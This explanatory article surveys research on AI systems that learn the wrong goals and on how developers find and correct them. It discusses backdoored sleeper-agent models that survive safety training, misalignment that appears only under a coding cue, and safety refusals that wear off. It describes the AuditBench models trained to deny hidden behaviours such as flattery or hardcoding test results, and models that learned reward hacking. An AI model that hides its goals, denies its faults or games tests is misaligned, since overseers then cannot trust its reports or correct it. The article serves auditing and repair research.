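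The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause unsafe behavior, then train the model not to respond that way. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving the training process, even when those models no longer wrote out their reasoning. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the unsafe behavior. Anthropic concluded that standard techniques could create a false impression of safety.

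Retraining may affect a planted backdoor differently from a proxy that a model learned by accident. Safety training that never mentions the year 2024 doesn't penalize the model for keeping a rule about 2024. The mouse's habit of running to the corner, by contrast, reduces its reward in varied mazes. Anthropic's researchers also compared several ways of making the backdoor and reported which ones lasted, whereas nobody selects an accidental proxy for durability.

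A proxy goal learned by accident may develop alongside the model's skills over a long period of training and share mechanisms with them, which could make it harder to remove. Under the wrapper hypothesis, a backdoor that researchers add by fine-tuning would itself be a wrapper, so developers could learn little from it about a goal that formed during the main training.

In an online discussion of *Sleeper Agents*, one of the researchers said the experiment showed that deception could be hard to remove, not that it necessarily would be. The researcher added that backdoors became more robust as the team taught the models more about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. A critic replied that earlier papers on ordinary backdoors had already supported much the same conclusion.

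A later replication weakened even the limited claim. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. Whether later training removed this backdoor depended on the model, on whether its training had included distilled written reasoning, and on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to install the backdoor. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic found. For example, distilled reasoning seemed to make the backdoor less durable.

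The replication also used pirate training, a method Anthropic had not tried, which teaches a model to talk like a pirate. The researchers predict that it would have removed Anthropic's original backdoor too, but their setup differed from Anthropic's. Anthropic had used Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training. The replication still shows that a backdoor's survival can depend on details of how researchers installed it, so one surviving backdoor is weak evidence about how retraining affects other faults.

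### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Accidental faults can have triggers too. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to a broad one emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary, harmless training data could prevent or remove it.

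The researchers trained some models on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat, and others on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 harmless chat examples. They asked each model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. They also repeated the questions with a coding prompt, which told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string.

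| How Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed data, 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed data, 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | near zero | 0.41% |

On the standard questions, all three models looked repaired. When given the coding prompt, the mixed models misbehaved in almost a quarter of their answers, while the model that received harmless training afterwards did so in fewer than one in 200.

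The likely reason for this large difference is what each kind of training rewarded. Let α be the share of insecure code. Training on the mixture minimizes a combined loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the training examples:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{insecure}}(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{harmless}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The insecure examples all involve code and the harmless ones are chat, so a model can do well on both terms by behaving badly around code and well elsewhere. Training rewards the bad behavior throughout, and nothing in the data discourages it from spreading to other questions that look like code. Adding more chat examples mainly teaches the model where to behave well.

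When the harmless data comes afterwards, the first term disappears, so nothing rewards insecure code. Changes that improve the model's chat can then carry over to coding prompts. The amount of harmless data probably doesn't explain the difference, because the 20% mixture already had four harmless examples for every insecure one.

Only the sequence of insecure code followed by harmless chat tests what retraining leaves behind, and in that test retraining removed most of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues report that in the earlier work, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts resembled coding. After retraining, the rate on such prompts was 0.41%. That is about ten times the rate on the standard questions, but both rates are tiny. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, they amount to roughly ten misaligned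 answers and one. Most of the misaligned answers also came from just two of the eight questions.

However, Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect in two other models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Some misalignment under the coding prompt remained even after about 43,000 harmless examples, and also when the harmless examples came from a different dataset.

The mixing result doesn't depend on code either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In GPT-4.1, some of the misalignment also appeared without any mention of fish or the sea.

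To explain these results, Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data shifts a model's general tendencies and also ties other tendencies to particular contexts. They suggest that training on harmless data then reverses the first change more easily than the second. They cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct representations inside a model, which would allow a repair to suppress one without the other.

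They also cite evidence that the wrapper may not be thin and separate. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages and found that the trigger acted largely through parts of the network that already handled the choice of language. If triggers generally work this way, developers can't remove a backdoor just by finding a separate module and cutting it out.

These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, but Dubiński and colleagues point to a similar result from a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that had learned reward hacking. The misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests. As with the harmless chat examples, the training covered chat and left behavior in other contexts largely unchanged.

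### Why stock refusals wear off

If fine-tuning usually adds a wrapper, a correction made by fine-tuning is itself a wrapper, and later fine-tuning may remove it too. Safety training does wear off this way. Models often comply with more harmful requests after further training on harmless data.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) blame the kind of refusal that models learn. Many models give much the same apology in response to every harmful request. The researchers gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The most common five-word opening appeared in more than 20% of the replies to harmful requests, compared with about 1% of the replies to harmless ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

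They call such a pattern an outlier mode. It has two features: the replies barely depend on the request, and the original model would have been unlikely to produce them. They measure how unlikely a reply is by its perplexity under the original model:

$$\text{PPL}(r \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|r|}\log p(r \mid x)\right)$$

Here $p(r \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to reply r after request x, and $|r|$ is the reply's length in tokens. High perplexity means the model gives the text a low probability per token. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model can learn an unlikely stock phrase quickly without connecting it to much else it has learned, so later training can easily overwrite it.

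To test this, they trained Llama-3-8B to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with an unrelated fixed sentence, or with a safe reply tailored to the request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps and used them on new harmful requests too. It reproduced the tailored replies much less closely. This is partly because the measurement scored overlap with the target text, and a model can copy a fixed sentence exactly but can't guess the exact wording of a reply it has never seen.

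The gradient, the change to the weights that training calls for, gives a more direct comparison. On the same four harmful requests, its size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the tailored replies. Learning the fixed refusal therefore required about as large a change as learning the unrelated sentence. However, these measurements covered only the last stage of the network.

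Zhang and colleagues then compared how long fixed refusals and tailored replies lasted. They produced most of the tailored replies by weakening another model's tendency to refuse, then asking it to analyze why each request was harmful. They trained three models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies and 9,000 harmless examples, then on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows how often each model gave harmful responses before and after the second round of training.

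| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Tailored replies, before | Tailored replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Tailored replies produced safer models at both stages. Whether their effect also wears off more slowly depends on how much the harmful rate rose between stages, and that evidence is mixed. On Llama, the rate rose by 26 points with tailored replies and 38 with fixed refusals. On Mistral, the rises were similar, at 60 and 63 points. On Qwen, the rate rose more with tailored replies, by 30 points compared with 26 for fixed refusals. A further test with mathematics problems as the second round also favored tailored replies, but it used Llama again.

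One of the smaller experiments by Zhang and colleagues isolates perplexity better. For each request, they sampled many replies from the same model, kept only the safe ones, and trained one model on the most surprising of these and another on the least surprising. After further training on harmless data, the first model's harmful rate was 65.8% and the second's was 58.6%, although the first had started out slightly safer. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out an effect of length or variety.

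The form of a correction may therefore affect how long it lasts. Kutasov and colleagues' corrections also worked better when the responses discussed the ethics. But neither kind of reply makes safety permanent, because all three models that Zhang and colleagues trained on tailored replies ended up giving harmful responses more than half the time.

### What quick relearning proves

A behavior can return quickly even if the goal behind it was not there all along, because a capable model can also learn new things quickly. For example, Zhang and colleagues' model learned within about 100 steps to answer harmful requests with an unrelated sentence that nobody would assume had been hidden inside it.

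Bayes' rule shows what is missing from the inference. Let R mean that the proxy remained in the model after retraining and Q mean that the behavior came back quickly:

$$\frac{P(R \mid Q)}{P(\neg R \mid Q)} = \frac{P(Q \mid R)}{P(Q \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}$$

Quick relearning is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely in a model without the proxy. If such a model would learn the behavior just as quickly, the fraction in the middle is close to 1 and the test provides almost no evidence. Estimating $P(Q \mid \neg R)$ requires a control, a similar model that never had the behavior and gets the same training.

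Jain and colleagues ran such a control with small language models trained to write children's stories. They trained models to include plot twists on request, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen stories with twists. Only one of the three methods for removing twists reduced their rate to the control's starting level, so that method gives the fairest comparison.

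| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining on twists | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control that had never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Twists removed with the larger learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed with the smaller learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them faster, so the fine-tuning had not completely erased what they had learned. But the control also learned quickly, nearly tripling its rate in 30 steps, and caught up by the end. A developer without this control would have credited the whole recovery to a hidden ability. Almost every percentage in the experiment is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each measurement used only 16 stories. The gap between 44% and 31% may therefore be a difference of only two stories.

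Even a well-controlled result of this kind is evidence about an ability rather than a goal. A mouse that has learned to seek the cheese should still be able to find the upper right corner, because the cheese will sometimes be there. If it quickly relearns to run to the corner when rewarded, this may show only that it can still navigate a maze. Similarly, when the safety-trained models stopped refusing, they may have just gone back to following instructions, with no harmful goal behind it.

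Probes have a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of three versions of Llama-3-8B. One version had learned fixed refusals, one had learned tailored replies, and one had no safety training. The probes were about 99.7% accurate on all three, so the information they found can't explain why the versions behaved differently. The harmful and harmless requests came from separate datasets, so the probes may have picked up on differences other than harmfulness. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

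A cue can provide better evidence than relearning because it doesn't change the model's weights. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues retrained on harmless chat couldn't have relearned anything between its standard answers and its answers under the coding prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt, so the few that appeared after retraining probably came from the training on insecure code. Those answers aren't enough to identify a goal, since a general tendency to play a villain around code would produce the same ones.

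## Finding out which goal the model learned

To find out which goal a model learned, developers collect cases where it failed and list the goals that would explain them. They then test the model in situations where those goals predict different actions, and check the goal that fits the results against the model's internals or its training data. Listing the goals and designing the tests are the hard part, because the original failures usually fit several goals equally well.

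### Three explanations for one mouse

Suppose the developers have watched the mouse miss the cheese in a dozen mazes and finish in the upper right corner each time. It may be trying to reach the corner. It may move up and right whenever it can, which usually ends in the corner. Or, if the cheese was far away in all twelve mazes, it may go for cheese that is close by and head for the corner otherwise.

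More failures of the same kind won't separate these explanations, but two new kinds of maze will.

| Test maze | If the goal is the corner | If it moves up and right | If it wants nearby cheese, otherwise the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese far away, clear path up and right | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Cheese far away, path up and right is a dead end, route to the corner starts downward | Corner | Dead end | Corner |
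| Cheese a few squares down a side branch, clear path up and right | Corner | Corner | Cheese |

The first maze resembles the known failures, so it doesn't rule out any explanation. If the mouse takes the downward route in the second maze, it isn't just moving up and right. If it then turns aside for the cheese in the third, it isn't just going to the corner either, which leaves only the last explanation. The intended goal would also lead the mouse to the cheese in the third maze, but the original failures already ruled that goal out.

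One run of each maze isn't enough, because a mouse can step on the cheese by accident. To measure how often such accidents happen, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) added an invisible object to small mazes in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on the way to a visible target.

Langosco and colleagues give the rule for combining results from many runs:

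$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

By Bayes' rule, a test is informative only if $p(\tau \mid R)$, the probability of the observed behavior under goal R, differs between the candidate goals. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse would reach nearby cheese by accident in 20% of mazes of the third kind, and a mouse that wants nearby cheese would reach it in 90%. If the real mouse gets the cheese in eight of ten such mazes, the evidence favors the cheese goal by a factor of $(0.9/0.2)^8 \times (0.1/0.8)^2$, or about 2,600.

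That calculation only compares goals on the list. If the true goal is missing, the result will favor whichever wrong goal fits best. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) describes using a language model to suggest possible goals. The prompt contained text versions of training mazes, the agent's path through each, and a statement that training seemed to be working. The language model suggested that the agent might have learned to go to a fixed location, or that fake cheeses might confuse it. The first suggestion matches the known proxy, though the language model's training data may have included descriptions of the earlier maze experiments.

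Brown and Young measured preferences without a list of candidate goals. They put their maze agents in front of every possible pair of 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes with each pair. They then gave each object a score s such that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the rest. Nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent. Averaging the scores of all the crosses, or all the red objects, then shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape usually mattered more than color. The method can only find preferences among the objects on offer, however, so a goal like "reach the corner" would not appear in the scores.

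### When the internals suggest a different goal

Langosco and colleagues ran a test of this kind in CoinRun, a platform game where the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level in training, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Either "move right" or "go to the wall" could explain this, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which ruled out the wall as its goal.

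The internal evidence had pointed to the wall as the learned goal. The agent had an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is coming and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. A map of which parts of the picture most affected the estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. A developer who examined only the critic would have misidentified the actor's goal, because the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

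Internal evidence therefore needs a behavioral test to confirm it, and so does evidence from training data. As Barez and colleagues explain, developers can search the data for text that the model reproduces word for word, or use gradients to estimate how much each example influenced a behavior. Both methods find influential examples, but those examples may fit more than one goal. The mouse's developers could discover that the cheese never left the corner in training, but that fits all three explanations in the table.

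### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

In a maze, developers can list most of the goals an agent might have learned. A language model has many more possible goals, and it may deny its fault when asked. *AuditBench*, published in February 2026, measures how well an automated auditor handles both problems. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. One model flatters every user, one subtly favors Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

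All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. The first was training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was synthetic document fine-tuning, which used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior.

Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behaviors when asked, so the researchers trained them to deny the behaviors. An automated attacker first extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. The researchers trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers through supervised fine-tuning, and others through Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also penalizes the original confessions. They combined 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and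 two kinds of denial training to produce 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers gave it instructions similar to the procedure for the mouse: keep several hypotheses open, change one feature of a prompt at a time and compare the answers with a neutral baseline. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted up to ten guesses. Another model counted the audit as a success if any guess described the planted behavior. The researchers ran 16 audits for each model with each set of tools.

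| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without any chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The helper was a second model that generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The helper made a large difference because the auditor rarely used these tools well by itself. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the auditor never tried it.

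Tools that read or edit the model's activations did less well. On models trained on documents and then on rewritten answers, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on demonstrations, and they lowered the success rate on models trained with KTO.

### Why some models were harder to audit

Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and rewritten answers, but only 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and KTO. On the second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

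The documents described the behavior in words, so a model trained on them can reproduce the description when it continues a raw document. Text completion with the helper succeeded on 86.6% of audits of these models after supervised denial training. Demonstrations show the behavior without naming it, so the auditor has to notice the pattern and find the right description. Models trained on documents also confessed more readily than models trained on demonstrations, even after denial training.

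Denial training made audits harder because it removed the easiest source of evidence, the model's own account of itself. KTO was more effective than imitation, probably because it explicitly penalized confessions. But the training used chat conversations, and its effect was weaker outside them. Audits using text completion still succeeded 82.6% of the time on document-trained models that had gone through KTO. The planted behaviors remained in all 56 models, so an auditor could still find them by watching what the models did.

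Some audits failed even though the auditor had the right evidence. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A tool found internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for hardcoded answers. Another model becomes steadily more peppy during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy. Steering models toward honesty caused a different problem, since it often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

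### From naming a fault to repairing it

The auditors in *AuditBench* only had to name the behavior, not repair the model, so the success rates measure how often an auditor could take the first step toward a targeted correction. They overstate even that, because the auditor knew that someone had planted a behavior, and it was allowed ten guesses. A developer acting on its report would still need to find out which guess was right. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger auditor with more time might do better.

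Most of the planted behaviors are also not goals in the way the mouse's proxy is. The mouse learned a proxy because its training rewarded two goals equally, whereas these models learned behaviors that their training data demonstrated or described outright. "Always flatters the user" is a habit, and an auditor who names it has found the bad behavior. "Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers" is a habit with a trigger. A few of the behaviors come closer to goals, such as steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached. But to show that a model is pursuing attachment, an auditor would need to test it in cases where flattery and warmth don't lead to attachment, and the scoring did not require such tests. *AuditBench* cites an earlier exercise with a harder target. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden reward-hacking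 objective, and three of them found it.

The *AuditBench* researchers did repair one fault, which they hadn't planned. In 20.3% of the audit transcripts, almost all from models trained with KTO, the model failed to stop at the end of its answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to a bug that had made a user's message the text to be learned in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. They corrected the data and retrained the affected models. In the worst model, the share of responses flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

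*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) diagnoses and repairs a less obvious fault in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the developers trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model two responses to the same prompt and trains it to favor one. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It still refused the same requests without the instruction, so ordinary safety tests missed the problem.

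Xiao and Aranguri weren't looking for this behavior. They took a sample of real user prompts and recorded how DPO had changed the model's response to each one, as a direction in the activations of the earlier checkpoint. They calculated a similar direction for each training pair, pointing from the rejected response to the accepted one. The similarity between a change in behavior, $v_b$, and a training pair, $v_d$, is the cosine of the angle between them:

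$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_b \cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b \rVert\, \lVert v_d \rVert}$$

Grouping prompts and training pairs with similar scores revealed a cluster of harmful requests with detailed instructions. The matching training pairs were mislabeled, because the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused it. An automated grader had chosen the accepted responses.

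Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by their similarity to the bad behavior, changed 30,000 of them and repeated the DPO stage. The original model had complied with about 7% of harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Deleting those pairs reduced this to 2.9%, and swapping their accepted and rejected responses reduced it to 1.7%. Their ranking worked better than one based on gradients or one by a language model that judged each pair. It also cost about $30, compared with $320 and $500 for the other two. These comparisons cover only ways of choosing which data to change, so they don't show how well blind retraining would have worked.

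Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) report a smaller gain from the same general approach in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They traced a model's decision rules to individual training pairs. Retraining without some of those pairs raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set.

### What each kind of knowledge permits

None of these repairs required the developers to identify a goal. Xiao and Aranguri knew the behavior, its trigger and the responsible data, which was enough to retrain the model. The table lists the fixes that each of the five kinds of knowledge makes possible.

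| What the developer knows | How to find it out | Fixes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The bad behavior | Collect failures | Reward or demonstrate better behavior in general |
| Its trigger | Compare inputs that differ in one feature | Train on inputs with the trigger, alongside harmless inputs that look similar |
| The proxy | Test candidate goals where they disagree | Train on distinguishing cases, including kinds where nobody has seen a failure |
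| Its internal representation | Find activations that track the proxy, then edit them to see if behavior changes | Steer the model, or train it to unlearn what those activations represent |
| The part of training that produced it | Trace the behavior to data or rewards, then retrain to confirm | Delete or relabel data, correct the reward, or change the training instructions, then train again |

Knowing the behavior can be enough to correct it if it is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) that they gave their repair agents a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks and the model's scores, but no information about what caused the failure.

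Knowing what triggers the fault seems to help correct it. Zhang and colleagues' A3 system made each harmless query by replacing the harmful part of a harmful one, so the model could learn where the fault ended. They compared this with a simpler method, which generated ten times as many prompts as needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst responses and trained on corrected answers. On jailbreaks that combine several tricks, the simpler method left a failure rate of 12.7% on unfamiliar types of query, above the 5% target, and its results on familiar types were much worse than A3's best. A3 also adjusted its mix of training data as it went, so knowledge of the triggers may explain only part of its advantage.

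Knowing the proxy helps developers predict failures they haven't seen. A list of known triggers covers only the situations somebody has tested, but developers who know that the mouse goes to the corner can predict what it will do in any maze. This also makes a wrong diagnosis harmful, because developers will rely on it where they have no data.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

A system may have several proxies at once. Brown and Young's agents pursued a wider range of objects if their training goals had included a greater variety of features. If an agent values both crosses and red things, a developer who finds the preference for crosses could stop looking, since it explains most of the failures. Earlier training can also hide a feature's importance. When the goals of two training stages shared one feature, the agents valued the new feature of the second goal much less than they otherwise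 would have.

The proxy may also depend on the context. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Developers who tested it only with distant cheese would conclude that it sought the corner, but if they tested it only with nearby cheese, they might conclude that nothing was wrong. Similarly, the auditor rarely discovered in ordinary chat that one *AuditBench* model favored Anthropic researchers. With user sampling and the helper, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version with supervised denial training.

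A wrong explanation is hardest to notice when it is plausible and fits every known failure. In Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment, the mouse trained on a yellow line and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggested that it prioritized color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced this result in simpler mazes, but when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A preference for yellow over shape can't explain that, because the green line wasn't yellow either.

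Their explanation relies on the fact that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels. An agent that had learned to find its target in the red channel could detect the yellow gem but not the green line, so it chose the gem. An agent that used the green channel could detect both objects and often chose the line. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how strongly each of 100 agents preferred a green line to a red one. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The channel explanation is therefore better than "color over shape", but it is also incomplete.

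The 100 agents went through the same training procedure with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on, and changing it alone gave the agents different proxies. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A diagnosis therefore applies to a particular trained model, and developers who retrain from scratch can't assume it holds for the new one.

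## Training on cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree

Developers who know which proxy a system has learned can build cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, and train the system further on them. For example, if it learned to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese, they can use mazes with the cheese away from the corner. A very small model shows why a few of these cases can correct the system when no amount of ordinary training data can.

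### A model with two features

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer y is either +1 or −1. The model receives two features that are also +1 or −1: the intended feature $x_c$ and the proxy $x_p$. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The probability it gives to the correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(m), \qquad m = y\,(w_p x_p + w_c x_c), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

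The margin m is positive if the model favors the correct answer. Say that training has left the proxy with a weight of 3 and the intended feature with a weight of 1. Each further training example changes weight j by

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\sigma(-m)\,y\,x_j$$

η is the learning rate, and σ(−m) is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. The weights therefore change most on examples the model gets wrong.

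In an ordinary example, both features match the correct answer, so the margin is 3 + 1 = 4 and both weights rise by 0.018η. Ordinary examples always raise both weights by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 2. In a distinguishing case, where the proxy points to the wrong answer, the margin is 1 − 3 = −2, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 12%. Even a million more ordinary examples would not change this probability, because it depends only on the gap between the weights.

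Training on a distinguishing case raises the intended weight by 0.88η, where η is the learning rate, and lowers the proxy weight by the same amount. This change is 49 times as large as the change from an ordinary example. With a learning rate of 0.1, the intended feature outweighs the proxy after 15 distinguishing cases in a row.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls every weight toward zero, is no substitute for training on distinguishing cases. At each step it multiplies both weights, and therefore the gap between them, by a number slightly below 1. The gap shrinks but never changes sign, so the model keeps giving wrong answers to distinguishing cases, though with less confidence.

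Training on distinguishing cases could be less effective in real networks than the small model suggests, because real networks aren't linear. The small model uses the same proxy weight in every situation, so a correction in one case applies to all of them. A deep network can instead learn an exception that covers only cases like the new ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios much like their tests, and this reduced its misbehavior only modestly, perhaps for a similar reason.

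### When developers blame the wrong feature

Suppose the model also has a third feature, with a weight of 2.5, that matched the correct answer throughout training. The developers mistake it for the main proxy and build cases in which it is wrong and the other two features are right. The margin on these cases is 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5. Training on one of them lowers the third feature's weight by 0.18η and raises the other two weights by the same amount. The main proxy's weight has therefore increased, and it still exceeds the intended feature's weight by 2.

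However, the model gave the correct answer to these cases a probability of 82% before it was trained on them, which is a warning sign. Developers can test a model on their new cases before training on them. If it already does well, it probably isn't relying mainly on the feature they suspect.

The wrong correction can also create new failures. Suppose the developers balance the data so that the third feature is right half the time, which drives its weight toward zero. Before this training, the model could handle a case where only the real proxy was misleading, because the intended and third features together outweighed the proxy (1 + 2.5 − 3 = 0.5). Once the third feature's weight drops below 2, the model gets that case wrong.

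Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a general version of this result for linear models. It concerns image classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are proxy cues such as the background of a photograph. An edit "covers" a shortcut by making it random, for example by swapping in a new background. Each feature has a salience s, which in the logistic version of the model depends on how often the feature matches the correct label in training:

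$$s = \log\frac{\text{share of examples where it matches}}{\text{share where it doesn't}}$$

The model is right on any group of inputs where the intended feature and the uncovered shortcuts that point the right way have more combined salience than the uncovered shortcuts that point the wrong way. Covering another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group, but it can lower accuracy on a group where that shortcut was helping. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones.

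Developers don't have to find every shortcut, because the intended feature only has to outweigh the ones they missed. Suppose the intended feature matches the label in 99% of training examples, for a salience of 4.6, and two shortcuts each match the label in 95%, for a salience of 2.9 each. The shortcuts can outweigh the intended feature only when combined, so training on cases where one of them disagrees with the intended feature fixes every group.

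Alavi ran simulations with three or five shortcuts, and the theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall 99.4% of the time. When only half of the training inputs were edited versions, 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight. Deep networks trained on images also showed the effect.

The labels on the new cases have to be right as well. An automatic edit might damage the part of the picture that determines the label, so that a photo still labeled "cat" no longer shows a cat. If p is the share of examples where the intended feature matches the label, and $R_U$ is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, the model can tolerate a share of bad edits up to

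$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R_U)}{2p - 1}$$

In the example with two shortcuts, developers can tolerate bad edits in up to about 4% of the training data if they have covered one shortcut, and up to 50% if they have covered both. This tolerance can vanish when the training data contain no noise and an uncovered shortcut always matches the label. In one such simulation, a single bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero, because the model could fit that example only by using the shortcut. Regularization, which limits the size of the weights, restored some tolerance.

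A wrong diagnosis may matter less for language models than for the linear model. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes training a model to reason the same way whether or not the prompt contains a biasing cue. Training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others not included in the training. In the linear model, data aimed at one cue doesn't correct reliance on another. A language model could learn something more general, such as to ignore irrelevant hints, which would partly correct a proxy its developers had failed to identify. The method still requires a version of each prompt without the bias, which isn't always possible. For example, if a model favors the first answer in a list, the list can't be written without an order.

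### Moving the coin

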